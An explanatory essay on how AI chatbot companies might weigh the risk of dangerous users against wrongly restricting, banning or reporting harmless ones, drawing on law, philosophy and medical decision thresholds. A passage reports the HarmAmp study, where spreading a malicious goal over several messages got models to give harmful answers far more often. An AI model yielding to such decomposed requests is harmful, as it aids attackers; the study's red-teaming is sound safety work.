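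Existing programmes mostly admit institutions. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* invites applications from organizations, which must describe themselves and their planned uses. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that already have service agreements with OpenAI, which also considers their biosafety and security controls. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction for some researchers". A student, an independent scientist or a new company without biosafety and security controls may have a good reason to ask but no way to qualify.

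Anthropic's programmes are narrow too. According to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, its Fable models still block professional questions about biology and drug development. The company is working with the US government on life scientists' access to its stronger Mythos models and has enrolled the first participants. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 · Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program as invite-only.

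Governments can also decide who may use a model. In June 2026 the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both models offline. Two weeks later the government allowed Mythos 5 to return for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026). Nationality is a poor guide to intent, and the original rule would have excluded foreign security staff who protect hospitals and banks.

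The cybersecurity expert Alex Stamos objected that research on Fable had revealed no risks beyond those of other public models, as the Winnipeg Free Press reported in *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). If he was right, attackers could use another model, while defenders who followed the rules lost a useful tool.

Verification is a reasonable way to give a vaccine laboratory details that a company would withhold from the public. It is little use to the novelist, who has no professional license to show. The man who plans to poison his father never has to go through verification, because he asks only for unrestricted information.

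### When harmless questions add up to a plan

To notice that man, a system has to consider his questions together, and HarmAmp shows how much a model can miss otherwise. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer 10% of the time when a simulated user stated the whole malicious goal in one message, but in 86% of conversations when the user spread the goal over several messages. Part of the increase comes from having more chances to fail, but four independent chances at 10% would produce a harmful answer in only about 34% of conversations. GPT-5 mini's rate rose from 0% to 14%.

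TrajSafe stopped most of these attempts, but HarmAmp is easier than the case of the poisoner. Many of its steps look suspicious on their own, such as asking for a fake persona that would appeal to a particular lonely teenager. HarmAmp also counts a conversation as harmful only if the chatbot gives a harmful answer, and the poisoner may never need one. Guo and colleagues tested single conversations and left harm that spans several sessions to later work.

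OpenAI's safety summaries carry information between chats, but ChatGPT writes one only after a conversation shows signs of danger, and the poisoner's questions show none. To catch him, a company would have to remember ordinary questions about medicine, death and inheritance, and search every user's chats for combinations of them.

Such a search would also find the novelist. In a few months of research, she might ask about the same medicine, medical checks and inheritance rules, and then ask several questions about poison. Murder is so rare that nearly everyone the search flagged would be harmless.

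A company could still use this weak evidence to decide how much detail its chatbot gives in the next answer. If either user then asked for a lethal dose, the chatbot could withhold it, which would barely hinder the novelist and might stop the poisoner. The poisoner could get around this by opening a second account, switching to another company's chatbot or looking up one of the answers in a library.

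## When is it fair to act before someone has done wrong?

A company that acts on forecasts treats some people worse for things they have not done. Philosophers and legal scholars have argued for decades about when this is fair, mostly in the context of crime. Their arguments allow mild precautions on fairly weak evidence. Bans and referrals to the police need much stronger evidence. That evidence should come from what the user has said or done, because his resemblance to other people reveals little about him.

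### Punishing someone in advance

In 1992 the philosopher Christopher New argued that it could be just to punish someone for a crime he was certain to commit but had not yet committed. New's example was a driver called Algy, who offers to pay a speeding fine before he speeds. Kaiserman's *What's Wrong with Prepunishment?* makes the example harsher. A sheriff called Ben knows that Algy will speed tomorrow and that nobody will be able to punish him afterwards, so he jails Algy for the night against his will. In the morning Ben releases Algy, who then speeds.

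Algy is still innocent when he goes to jail, which is the obvious objection to punishing him in advance. New replied that this objection assumes what it needs to prove. If Ben knows that Algy will commit the offence, New saw no reason why Algy should deserve punishment less today than he will tomorrow. Lake (2010), in *Compatibilist Objections to Prepunishment*, describes the view New was attacking as a "baseless temporal bias". Kaiserman adds that people sometimes seem to deserve things in advance. A soldier who volunteers for a suicide mission deserves praise before he sets off, and if he backs out at the last minute, many would feel that he never deserved it.

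Saul Smilansky raised a better objection in 1994. Algy can still decide not to speed, and punishing him now ignores what Smilansky called a "window of moral opportunity". New answered in 1995 that if Ben really knows what Algy will do, waiting for him to change his mind is an "empty gesture". Kaiserman supports New with a thought experiment. If Algy owned a time machine that he was never going to use, he would be able to undo last week's speeding, but nobody would call it disrespectful to punish him for it. The ability to avoid an offence therefore can't by itself make punishment wrong.

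New and Kaiserman seem to have the stronger argument, but only because the example gives Ben knowledge that real forecasters lack. New accepted that we might never know enough about the future to punish anyone in advance. In the earlier example of a chatbot with 900 million users, a flagged user had about a one in 11,000 chance of being an attacker. Waiting to see what he does is meaningful, because he will almost certainly not attack. Smilansky's objection is therefore much stronger against a chatbot company than against Ben.

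The debate also leaves out prevention, which is usually a company's aim. Ben doesn't jail Algy to stop him from speeding, since he knows Algy will speed anyway. A company that bans a user because it fears an attack hopes to prevent the attack, and if it succeeds, there is no crime to punish. Kaiserman treats detaining people to prevent a crime as a separate practice that may sometimes be justified, but not as punishment.

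### Prevention without blame

A health authority may confine a traveller with a deadly infection even though she has done nothing wrong. In *Living Without Free Will* (2001), Derk Pereboom used this comparison to argue that a society could detain dangerous people without blaming them. The comparison also limits such detention. The authority shouldn't confine the traveller for longer than the disease requires, and it should make her as comfortable as it can, because she is giving up her freedom for other people's benefit.

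The comparison with quarantine is a better argument for temporary pauses, like those OpenAI has announced, than for permanent bans. Authorities sometimes accept many false positives by confining everyone who sat near an infected passenger, although most of them turn out to be healthy. But those people know why they are confined and roughly when it will end, and a test may clear them early. No test can show that a harmless user will stay harmless, so a ban may have no natural end. A traveller can also spread an infection without meaning to, while an attacker has to decide to attack, and someone may talk him out of it.

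In *Preventive Justice* (2014), the Oxford legal scholars Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner looked for general limits on preventive measures. The book covers police searches, detention before trial, indefinite detention of "dangerous" offenders and confinement for public health. According to the University of Oxford Faculty of Law's *Preventive Justice Project*, the state has good reasons to use coercion to protect the public, but preventive justice involves acting against people "before they have done any harm". Powers meant to protect people from each other can also make them less secure against the state.

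Ashworth and Zedner treat coercion as a last resort and call for procedural safeguards, oversight and review. They also discuss a presumption of harmlessness, a counterpart to the presumption of innocence. A company that adopted it would have to show that users were dangerous, rather than making them prove that they were safe.

Preventive measures often lack these safeguards. The legal scholar Ferzan points out that when a state acts outside the criminal law, it may avoid the procedural protections it owes a criminal defendant. Her example is Britain's control orders, which essentially confined terrorism suspects to their homes. A user banned because of a forecast has even fewer protections, since the same company writes the rule, judges the case and usually hears the appeal. A company can't lock anyone up, so it needs fewer safeguards than a state does, but this reasoning is much weaker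 when the company refers a user to the police, who can detain them.

Another option is to restrict everyone a little. Katz (2022) observes in *Preempting Oneself* that drug laws rest partly on the assumption that free drug use would lead to other crimes. These laws restrict many people who would never commit those crimes, but everyone can know in advance what to avoid. ChatGPT's limits on details of past mass attacks similarly apply to every user.

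### The gatecrashers

Suppose 1,000 people attend a stadium event, but only ten of them bought tickets. If all we know about John is that he was there, there is a 99% chance that he got in without paying. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012) use this case in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* to illustrate a puzzle. It seems wrong to convict John on the numbers but fine to convict him on a video, even if the video is no more likely to be right. A court that accepted the numbers could convict all 1,000 people, including the ten who paid. Ross notes that psychologists have confirmed this reluctance in people other than philosophers and named it the Wells effect.

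Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, suggested that purely statistical evidence lacks a suitable causal connection to the event it is used to prove. In her main example, a weaving cab forces a woman to swerve into a parked car at night, and six of the ten cabs in town belong to a company called Red Cab. The probability that Red Cab was responsible is therefore 60%, which would normally be enough for a civil court. But the number of red cabs in town has no suitable causal connection to the accident.

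Thomson described three kinds of evidence that would be causally linked to what they are used to prove. If a witness saw a red cab, the cab's colour would explain what he saw. If Red Cab had thrown its drivers a drunken party that evening, the party would explain the accident. And if a drunk driver crashed a red cab into a parked car four blocks away soon afterwards, his drunkenness would explain both that crash and the woman's accident.

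She acknowledged that a witness can be wrong more often than a statistic, but argued that a jury relying only on the number of red cabs would be right by luck, and that holding someone liable that way seems unjust. She also thought that how much assurance is required depends on the stakes. Criminal courts demand more assurance than civil courts because society considers it much worse to punish an innocent person than to let a guilty one go.

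Enoch and colleagues offer a different explanation, which they call sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person who holds it would probably not have held it if it were false. If John had bought a ticket, the video would probably not have shown him climbing the fence, and the court would have acquitted him. But the 99% figure would have been the same, so a court that relied on it would have convicted him anyway.

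But they don't think courts should care about sensitivity for its own sake. They ask whether you would choose for your children a legal system that uses only evidence of the philosophically better kind or one that convicts fewer innocent people, and they would choose the second. They distrust statistical evidence for a practical reason, which is that relying on it weakens the incentive to obey the law. If the court will convict John because of what the crowd did, buying a ticket won't protect him, so the law gives him no reason to buy one instead of climbing the fence.

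They concede that incentives vary between crimes. If nobody will commit a particular crime unless John does, he can avoid the statistical evidence by obeying the law. The legal scholar Michael Pardo prefers to test for safety, which roughly means that a belief could not easily have been wrong. Enoch and Spectre (2019) defend their own account against him in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*.

### What a user's own words can show

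Kaiserman points out that if Algy tells Ben he is going to speed, Algy's intention would explain both the statement and the speeding. Likewise, in Thomson's example, the driver's drunkenness explains both crashes. A user's own words can therefore be evidence about him as an individual. The table compares three kinds of evidence that an employee might attack his manager.

| Evidence | Example | Link to an attack | Would it exist if he were harmless? |
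|---|---|---|---|
| Stated intention | He writes that he will hurt his manager on Friday | The intention would cause both the message and the attack | Possibly, if he was angry, joking or writing fiction |
| Preparation | He asks how to find out when the manager is alone | The answer would help him attack | Possibly, if he wanted a private talk |
| Resemblance | He uses the chatbot at the same hours as earlier attackers | None known | Almost certainly |

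Resemblance to a group is not always easy to distinguish from individual evidence. Thomson gave an example of statistics that count as individual evidence. If the racial makeup of a company's workforce differs widely from that of the local population, the company may intend to discriminate, and that intention would explain both the figures and its rejection of a particular applicant. Similarly, if loneliness made some people both write to a chatbot all night and turn violent, writing at night would be weak individual evidence of danger. But the chatbot's company would have to establish that link, and nurses on night shifts and parents of newborns also write at those hours.

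If a man writes that he will hurt his manager on Friday, he is probably angry, and he may intend it at that moment. It is much less certain that he will do it because, as Fein, Vossekuil and Holden observed, many people who make threats do not pose a threat. A company can fairly ask him what he means, or read the rest of the conversation, even if it is not yet justified in treating the attack as likely.

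The incentive argument applies to chat monitoring too. The job applicant who has never mentioned violence can't avoid a flag by behaving well, because he wasn't flagged for doing anything wrong. He could obey a rule against threats, but such a rule also gives a real attacker a reason to keep his plans to himself, so a company that enforces it may get fewer warnings.

Enoch and colleagues would presumably accept some use of resemblance if it made decisions much more accurate. That argument would be hard to resist if a system that relied on resemblance were right 99% of the time, as in the stadium example. No known forecast of violence is nearly that accurate, so for now a company deciding whom to report doesn't have to choose between accuracy and individual evidence.

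### Can a belief wrong someone?

Basu argues in *What We Epistemically Owe To Each Other* that people can wrong each other merely by what they believe. In one of her examples, Mark has had a drinking problem but has been sober for eight months. Someone spills wine on his sleeve, and when he gets home his partner, Maria, smells it and concludes that he is drinking again. Basu thinks Maria owes him an apology for the belief itself, although the evidence supports it. In another example, a security guard, Jake, believes that a customer, Jada, has stolen a purse, but he does nothing because he dislikes his employer. Basu thinks he has still wronged Jada.

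Basu argues that we wrong a person when we treat them as an object whose behaviour is "to be predicted". If she is right, a company could wrong a user by giving them a risk score, even before it did anything with the score. But Basu accepts that predicting what people will do can be a way of caring for them. A friend who visits a depressed man because he has stopped answering messages is acting on a prediction, and the man may be grateful. A company could defend searching for suicidal users in the same way, though less convincingly, because it is not their friend.

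In *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing* ("doxastic" means "to do with belief"), Enoch and Spectre reject Basu's view. If Maria reached no conclusion, but the smell raised her estimate of the chance that Mark is drinking from 10% to 80%, he would probably be offended for much the same reason as if she had believed it. Yet it is hard to see how she could owe it to him to keep her estimate at 10% despite the new evidence. Enoch and Spectre conclude that any wrong lies in something connected to the belief, such as a racist attitude behind it or a failure to hear the other person's explanation.

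Their view fits chatbot companies better. It's unclear whether software believes anything, and a risk score is an estimate much like Maria's. But the company also stores the score, shows it to reviewers and may act on it without hearing from the user. The user can object to all of that without settling whether a belief can wrong him. For example, if ChatGPT carried an inaccurate note that he intended violence from one chat to the next, he could fairly ask OpenAI to correct it.

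### Defending other people

A company that fears an attack is a third party between a possible attacker and a possible victim. A third party may usually do to an attacker roughly what the victim could do in self-defence. The difficult cases involve someone who only appears to be a threat. Jeff McMahan described one in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing* (2005). A man's car breaks down at night, and he knocks on a door to ask for help. He doesn't know that his identical twin, a murderer, has escaped from prison and is hiding nearby. The resident mistakes him for the murderer and lunges at him with a knife.

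The harmless twin has done nothing to lose his right not to be stabbed. The resident had to act on the evidence available, and hesitating could have been fatal if the murderer had been at the door. This is a good reason not to blame the resident, but the twin should still get an apology and help with his medical bills. Similarly, even if Google acted reasonably when it closed the account of the San Francisco father who had photographed his son for a doctor, it owed him his account back once the police had cleared him.

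It also matters who created the appearance of danger. A man who points a realistic toy gun at a stranger as a joke has little reason to complain if a bystander knocks him down. A user who writes detailed threats to see how the chatbot will react is in a similar position. The job applicant is more like the harmless twin, because his only connection to the attackers is that he resembles them. A crime novelist falls in between, because she may know her questions look alarming but has a good reason to ask them.

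Duties to rescue are a strong reason to act. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), Peter Singer argued that someone who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond must pull the child out, even if it ruins his clothes. A company that reads a credible plan for an attack may be the only one able to warn anybody, and like the passer-by, it should act even if doing so causes it trouble. In the Tarasoff case, a California court required therapists in a similar position to protect their patients' potential victims.

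However, the passer-by ruins his own clothes, while much of the harm from a mistaken referral falls on the user. Kaiserman describes Victor Tadros's view of a case in which a trolley is about to hit five people, and you can save them only by pushing a man into its path. Tadros thinks you may push him if he would get only mild bruises, but not if it would break his leg. A slightly less detailed answer is like the bruises, so a company may impose it on harmless users to prevent a serious attack, but an armed police raid on an innocent family is at least as bad as the broken leg.

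Tadros allows greater harm to the man if he maliciously injured one of the five people yesterday. Kaiserman thinks this can also hold if he is going to injure one of them tomorrow. Kaiserman argues that if you know someone will punch you tomorrow, you may pull him in front of you today to block another person's punch. But this again depends on knowing what he will do, as Ben knew what Algy would do, so a company with a one in 11,000 chance of being right can't treat the user as though he already owed his victims something.

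People can easily overestimate how much they know when the possible harm is terrible. Policymakers often justify emergency powers by imagining a ticking bomb that will kill people unless someone intervenes. Zedner, in *Terrorism, the ticking bomb, and criminal justice values*, warns that the supposed scale and imminence of the threat can lead people to consider measures they would otherwise find indefensible. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, Van Rootselaar's chats from June 2025 look like a ticking bomb. The employees who read them at the time had reason for alarm, but they did not know that she would attack anyone.

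### Refusing, banning and reporting

A chatbot that declines to answer is not punishing the user. *Legal Reparations* (2014) quotes the philosopher Stanley Benn, who defined punishment as something deliberately inflicted on an offender "because of an offense he has committed". Punishment is also meant to be unpleasant, unlike a dentist's drill, which hurts only as a side effect. When a chatbot leaves the dose out of a novelist's poisoning scene, her disappointment is a side effect of keeping the dose from poisoners. She also normally has no right to the chatbot company's help with her book, so the company needs much less justification to withhold a detail than a court needs to punish her.

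This argument weakens as people come to depend on the service. A shopkeeper can readily refuse to sell someone a knife if there is another shop across the street, but the only pharmacist in a small town needs a stronger reason to refuse medicine. Someone who relies on a chatbot to do his job or understand his medical letters may lose a great deal if it stops helping him. Switching to a competitor may not help if that company uses the same classifier or receives the first company's flags.

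A refusal can also be unfair when the practical loss is small. Basu mentions the film *Pretty Woman*, in which shop assistants refuse to serve Julia Roberts's character because they don't believe she can pay. She could buy clothes elsewhere, but they have still treated her badly. A company should therefore base a refusal on the request or on what the user has said. If its only evidence is a resemblance, it should at most check the user's answers a little more carefully.

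A ban stops the harmless uses of the service along with the dangerous ones. It also prevents the user from showing that the forecast was wrong, which makes Smilansky's objection relevant again. A chatbot that refuses a dangerous request only after it is made gives the user a chance not to ask, which a ban beforehand takes away. A ban for an actual violation is easier to justify, because the user broke a rule he could have followed. Such a ban may even be a kind of punishment in Benn's sense.

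If a company bans someone because of a forecast, it should at least have good reason to think that milder steps would fail, give the person a chance to reply, and set a date to review the decision. A clear statement of intent and signs of preparation could together justify such a ban. Even a justified ban may not keep the person away, as Van Rootselaar's second account showed.

Telling a user's family is harder to justify than refusing to answer, because it exposes private thoughts and can't be undone. Consent matters a great deal, so it is fairer to notify a contact whom an adult has chosen than to pick a relative for him. The purpose also matters. When the company suspects a suicide crisis, the user bears the risk of a false alarm for his own protection, but when it fears an attack on somebody else, he bears that risk for another person's sake. The company should also consider whether the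 family is part of the danger. If a teenager has written that she is afraid of her father, the company shouldn't alert him.

A referral needs the most justification because it can expose the user to force that the company doesn't control. It is fairer than a ban in that a suspect can get a lawyer and a court may examine the evidence, but by then he may have spent weeks in custody, as the Brazilian farmer did. The best ground for a referral is a stated intention combined with preparation, because each makes an innocent explanation of the other less likely. A threat alone may be enough if it is specific and there is no time to ask what the user meant.

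Preparation alone is usually ambiguous, since a man who wants to know when his manager is alone may be planning to ask for a raise. Resemblance to earlier attackers does not justify a police referral at any precision companies have shown they can reach. If a company reported a job applicant on that basis, it could only tell the police that he used the chatbot at the same hours as some people who later hurt someone.

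## How should false positives be counted?

Even a company that acts only on good evidence will sometimes act against harmless people, so it has to decide how many such mistakes it would accept to prevent one serious harm. The simplest method is to compare the harm done by a wrong intervention with the good done by a right one. By this method, much weaker evidence can justify a cautious answer than a police visit. But the method assumes that many small losses can add up to more than a death, which some philosophers deny, and it requires numbers that companies mostly don't have.

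### A threshold for each intervention

Let *p* be the probability that a user will do some serious harm if the company does nothing. *B* is how bad that harm would be, *e* is the chance that the intervention prevents it, and *C* is the cost of the intervention to a harmless user. If the user is dangerous, acting avoids an expected harm of *eB*. If he is harmless, acting costs him *C*. The company should therefore act when

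*p* × *eB* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

which is the same as

*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *eB*)

The rule comes from medicine, where it gives the probability of disease above which a doctor should treat a patient. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) credits it to Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, who compared the benefit of treating a sick patient with the harm of treating a healthy one. The paper also notes that doctors have not used the rule widely.

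The more effective an intervention is, the less certain the company needs to be before using it. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a drug that prevents heart attacks but gives 1% of patients an equally harmful side effect. If the drug prevents one in ten heart attacks, only people with at least a 10% risk of one should take it. If it prevents one in five, the threshold falls to 5%. The calculation divides the harm of the side effect by the drug's effectiveness, because everyone who takes the drug risks the side effect, but at low probabilities the two formulas give nearly the same answer.

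The next table applies the rule to a chatbot company that fears an attack. The values are invented. One needlessly cautious answer counts as a loss of 1, and an attack counts as a loss of 10 million.

| Intervention | Cost to a harmless user (*C*) | Chance it prevents the attack (*e*) | Expected harm avoided (*eB*) | Threshold |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cautious answer | 1 | 0.1% | 10,000 | 0.01% |
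| Ban | 1,000 | 1% | 100,000 | 1% |
| Police visit | 100,000 | 30% | 3,000,000 | 3.2% |

A threshold of 0.01% is one in 10,000. In the earlier example of a chatbot with 900 million users, a flagged user had about a one in 11,000 chance of being an attacker, so the flag alone would not quite justify even a cautious answer. The flag would be enough if cautious answers prevented two attacks in 1,000 instead of one.

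The police threshold of 3.2% looks low, since at that probability police would visit about 30 harmless people for each attacker. But the threshold depends heavily on the assumption that a visit prevents 30% of attacks. Several visits to Jesse Van Rootselaar's home did not prevent the Tumbler Ridge attack. If visits prevented only 3% of attacks, the threshold would rise to 25%. The harm from a wrongful referral is just as uncertain. It could be a short talk on the doorstep or, as for the Brazilian farmer if he is innocent, 54 days in custody. *C* should be an average over all such outcomes, including the rare terrible ones.

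A ban might even make an attack more likely, because the company can no longer monitor the user. In that case *e* would be negative, and no probability of harm would justify the ban as a way to prevent an attack.

The company can also look for more evidence before it decides, by asking the user a clarifying question or having a person review the case. Pauker and Kassirer, in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), calculated two thresholds in the probability of disease for doctors who can order another test. The doctor should do nothing below the lower threshold, treat immediately above the higher one, and order the test in between. A chatbot company's checks take some of the user's time or privacy, so they aren't worthwhile for everyone, but they do much less harm than a wrongful ban.

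Responses that do different amounts of harm when mistaken also call for different written standards. The NYU Center on Tech Policy's *Between 998 and 911* proposes that companies refer users to the police only after human review and only for credible, specific and imminent threats of serious violence. Companies would choose their own response to content that is worrying but not clearly illegal.

### Blackstone's ten guilty men

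Criminal courts are much more reluctant to risk false positives. In the 1760s the English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Many lawyers take this to mean that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. In the formula, *C* is then 10 and *eB* is 1, so a jury should convict only if it is at least 91% sure (10 ÷ 11).

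*n Guilty Men* (Volokh, 1997) collects dozens of other proposed numbers, including 5 (from the judge Matthew Hale), 100 (from Benjamin Franklin) and 1,000 (from the medieval philosopher Maimonides). The corresponding thresholds are 83%, 99% and 99.9%.

*The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (1996) explains that the ratio of guilty people acquitted to innocent people convicted depends on how many defendants are guilty and how well juries can tell. A 91% threshold for conviction therefore doesn't guarantee Blackstone's ratio of ten to one. Suppose 900 defendants each have a 95% chance of being guilty, and another 100 each have a 10% chance. A jury that follows the rule convicts all 900, of whom 45 are innocent, and acquits the 100, of whom 10 are guilty. It convicts more than four innocent people for each guilty one it acquits, even though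 it applied the threshold correctly. A chatbot company that promised a fixed ratio of false positives to missed attackers would have the same problem, because the ratio would change with its users even if its standard stayed the same.

Blackstone's ratio is also a poor standard for refusals. A chatbot that needed to be 91% sure of harm before refusing would have to explain how to make a nerve agent to someone who was 90% likely to use it. *The consequences of error in criminal justice* (2015) points out that the principle became prominent partly because death was then the only penalty for many crimes. A harmless user who doesn't get an answer loses far less than an innocent person who is hanged. Even a referral to the police doesn't need a criminal court's standard of proof, since it starts an investigation and a court must still decide whether to punish anyone.

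The Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen objected to any fixed ratio of guilty people acquitted to innocent people convicted. "Everything depends on what the guilty men have been doing", he wrote, adding that something also depends on how the innocent man came under suspicion. By the same reasoning, a chatbot company should accept more false positives to prevent a massacre than to prevent a burglary, and more when the user's own threats raised the suspicion.

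### Comparing whole policies

A company also has to choose between policies that affect everyone. Vickers and Elkin introduced a method for comparing medical tests in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). It subtracts false positives from true positives after converting them to the same unit:

net benefit = true positives − false positives × [threshold ÷ (1 − threshold)]

The part in square brackets works like an exchange rate between false positives and true positives. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, give the example of 100 men who might have prostate cancer, 25 of whom have a dangerous form. A blood test picks out 72 of the men, including 22 of the 25. Suppose a doctor would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer, which is a threshold of 10%. Each unnecessary biopsy then cancels one-ninth of the benefit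 of finding a dangerous cancer. Using the test has a net benefit of 22 − 50/9, or 16.4, while giving all 100 men a biopsy has a net benefit of 25 − 75/9, or 16.7. The test would therefore make things slightly worse for this doctor's patients, even though it spares 25 men an unnecessary biopsy.

The same method works for the earlier example of 1,000 conversations, 100 of them dangerous. The company could act on none, 60, 170, 250 or all 1,000 of the conversations. Each column of the table shows the net benefit for an intervention with a different threshold. At a threshold of 1%, the company would accept 99 wrong interventions for each right one, but at 60% it would accept only two for every three right ones.

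| Policy | 1% threshold | 10% threshold | 30% threshold | 60% threshold |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Act on none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Act on 60 (42 dangerous) | 42 | 40 | 34 | 15 |
| Act on 170 (80 dangerous) | 79 | 70 | 41 | −55 |
| Act on 250 (92 dangerous) | 90 | 74 | 24 | −145 |
| Act on all 1,000 | 91 | 0 | −286 | −1,250 |

If the intervention barely burdens a harmless user, the best policy is to apply it to everyone. OpenAI's limits on details of past mass attacks are an example. If the intervention is burdensome, the company should act on only the 60 most suspicious conversations, and doing nothing is better than acting on 170. The company's sensitivity and false positive rate alone would not show which of these policies was best.

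People will disagree about the threshold, so Vickers and Elkin plot net benefit for a range of thresholds, which gives a decision curve. If one policy is best at every threshold a reasonable person might choose, the company can adopt it without settling the disagreement.

The method can also include the harm of the test itself. For example, if a doctor with a perfect scanner would scan at most 30 patients to find one cancer, the doctor should subtract one-thirtieth of the benefit of finding a cancer for each patient scanned. Monitoring software similarly reduces every user's privacy. Suppose a company thought it reasonable to scan the chats of at most ten million people to find one attacker. The harm of scanning 900 million users would then equal the benefit of finding 90 attackers, so if there were only 90 among them, even a perfect system would have no net benefit.

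### Can many small losses outweigh a death?

All these calculations add up losses across people. With the values in the first table, ten million needlessly cautious answers are as bad as one attack. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon rejected this kind of addition in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). In his best-known example, a worker at a television station is receiving painful electric shocks, and rescuing him would interrupt a match that millions are watching. Scanlon thought the station should rescue him no matter how many people are watching. According to the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, his theory, contractualism, requires a moral principle to be justifiable to each person individually, and no single viewer has an objection as strong as the worker's.

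Refusing to add up losses across people would often hurt harmless users rather than protect them. If a vaguer answer might save someone's life, no novelist who loses a detail has an objection as strong as the victim's. A company that refuses to add up losses should therefore give everyone the vaguer answer, whether it has a thousand users or a billion.

Scanlon's view has trouble with cases in which the number of people clearly matters. If a lifeguard can save either one swimmer or five, nearly everyone thinks he should save the five, although each of the six has the same objection to drowning. Scanlon replied that the one swimmer's claim balances the claim of one of the five, and the other four break the tie. He also suggested that a lesser harm can be weighed against a death if it is serious enough to be "relevant" to it, as permanent paralysis might be but a headache would not.

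Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, objects that Scanlon never explained what makes a harm relevant, and quotes Scanlon's later admission that he found this part of his book "least satisfactory". Zhang still defends a similar view, on which the number of people on each side matters in some conflicts but not in others. A company that accepted this view would probably weigh wrongful arrests against deaths, but not missing details in a novel.

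Norcross (1997) argues in *Comparing Harms* that enough headaches can outweigh a death. Enough sprained ankles are worse than one broken ankle, and enough headaches are worse than one sprain. If enough slightly milder harms can always outweigh a worse one, a chain of such steps leads from death down to headaches. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step fails, and Norcross finds every candidate implausible.

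Norcross adds that most people already accept trades of this kind. A national speed limit of 50 miles an hour would save many American lives, but few people think the country is obliged to impose one, even though the main benefit of driving faster is convenience. Drivers' consent to the risk doesn't explain why people accept this trade, because fast traffic also kills children and people who breathe the exhaust.

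Norcross has the better argument about chatbots, because companies face risks of death rather than certain deaths. If any chance of saving a life outweighed any amount of inconvenience, a chatbot could hardly answer questions about medicines, cars or kitchen knives. Cautious answers can also do serious harm. Of ten million vague answers, a few will go to people in emergencies, such as a parent whose child has just swallowed a cleaning product. If one in a million of those vague answers leads to a death, ten people die, and even Scanlon would have to weigh those deaths against the lives that caution saves.

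Most contractualists, including Scanlon, now accept at least some reasoning about risk in advance. According to the Encyclopedia, someone can reasonably accept a rule that permits driving, because he benefits from it and will probably not die in an accident. A chatbot user could accept a small risk of a false alarm for a similar reason.

But comparing individual risks can also go wrong. In a case from the philosopher Sophia Reibetanz, 100 people work in a field with a hidden mine. A man could disarm it but would certainly catch pneumonia. If he doesn't, one worker will suffer an injury ten times as bad. Each worker faces only a 1% risk, so the expected harm to each is smaller than the harm of certain pneumonia, yet it seems clear that the man should disarm the mine. A banned user could similarly point out that his loss is certain while each of his neighbours faces only a tiny risk. The company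 can't dismiss the danger for that reason, because the combined risk to the neighbours may be large.

Agreeing to a policy in advance also doesn't justify everything done under it. Frances Kamm's example is a city that lets its ambulances speed because this saves five patients for each pedestrian it kills. Many people accept that policy but think a driver who sees a pedestrian ahead must brake, even if the five patients will die because of the delay. By the same reasoning, a company may adopt a rule that will wrongly restrict some users, but once it knows a particular user is harmless, it should lift the restriction.

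### When the same people bear the errors

Suppose a system makes 1,000 false flags in a year, and each one deprives a user of a good answer. They could affect 1,000 people once each, or 20 people 50 times each. The second case should probably count as worse, even though the number of lost answers is the same. Someone who loses one answer can rephrase the question, but a crime writer who loses 50 can no longer use the service for work. The argument that users would accept the risk of false flags in advance is also weaker for the writer, who bears far more of that risk than other users for the same protection from violence.

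A company should count the people it wrongly flags as well as the wrong flags. It could also require stronger evidence before flagging someone again for the same kind of writing that a reviewer has already cleared. But it shouldn't automatically discount repeated flags. Lior's *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?* describes a lawsuit by the father of Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man who killed himself in October 2025. According to the suit, Google had flagged Jonathan's account 38 times in five weeks. Repeated flags may mean that a classifier keeps making the same mistake or that someone is in growing danger, and the company has to review them to find out which.

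Errors can also hurt some people more than others. A police visit is more dangerous for someone in a psychotic crisis, and a notice to parents is worse for a teenager whose father is violent. Members of a minority with a history of police abuse may have more to fear from a police visit. The formula can account for this with a larger *C*. If a wrongful visit does three times as much harm to someone severely ill, the threshold in the first table rises from 3.2% to 9.1%.

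Derek Parfit, who criticized Scanlon's rule against adding up losses, suggested that people have stronger moral claims the worse off they already are. On that view, wrongly banning an isolated disabled man should count for more than wrongly banning a rich executive, even if both lose equally useful help.

Setting different thresholds for different groups would treat people with the same estimated risk differently, as in the dispute over COMPAS scores. It would also require the company to know who is ill or belongs to a minority, which it usually shouldn't try to find out. It is often better to make the intervention less harmful for everyone, for instance by asking that a mental-health worker make the visit.

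### Costs to people who were never flagged

A policy can hurt users it never flags. Robert Diab, a Canadian law professor, argues in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* that people increasingly use chatbots to think through difficult emotions in private, and that they will hold back if anything they write could lead to a police report. Diab predicts this chilling effect but doesn't measure it.

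The best-known measurement comes from Wikipedia. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney counted monthly views of 48 English-language articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as car bombs and the Taliban. After Edward Snowden revealed in June 2013 how widely the US government monitored the internet, views fell by roughly 20–30%, depending on the method of calculation, and the trend changed from rising to falling. Reading such articles was legal, and most readers had nothing to hide.

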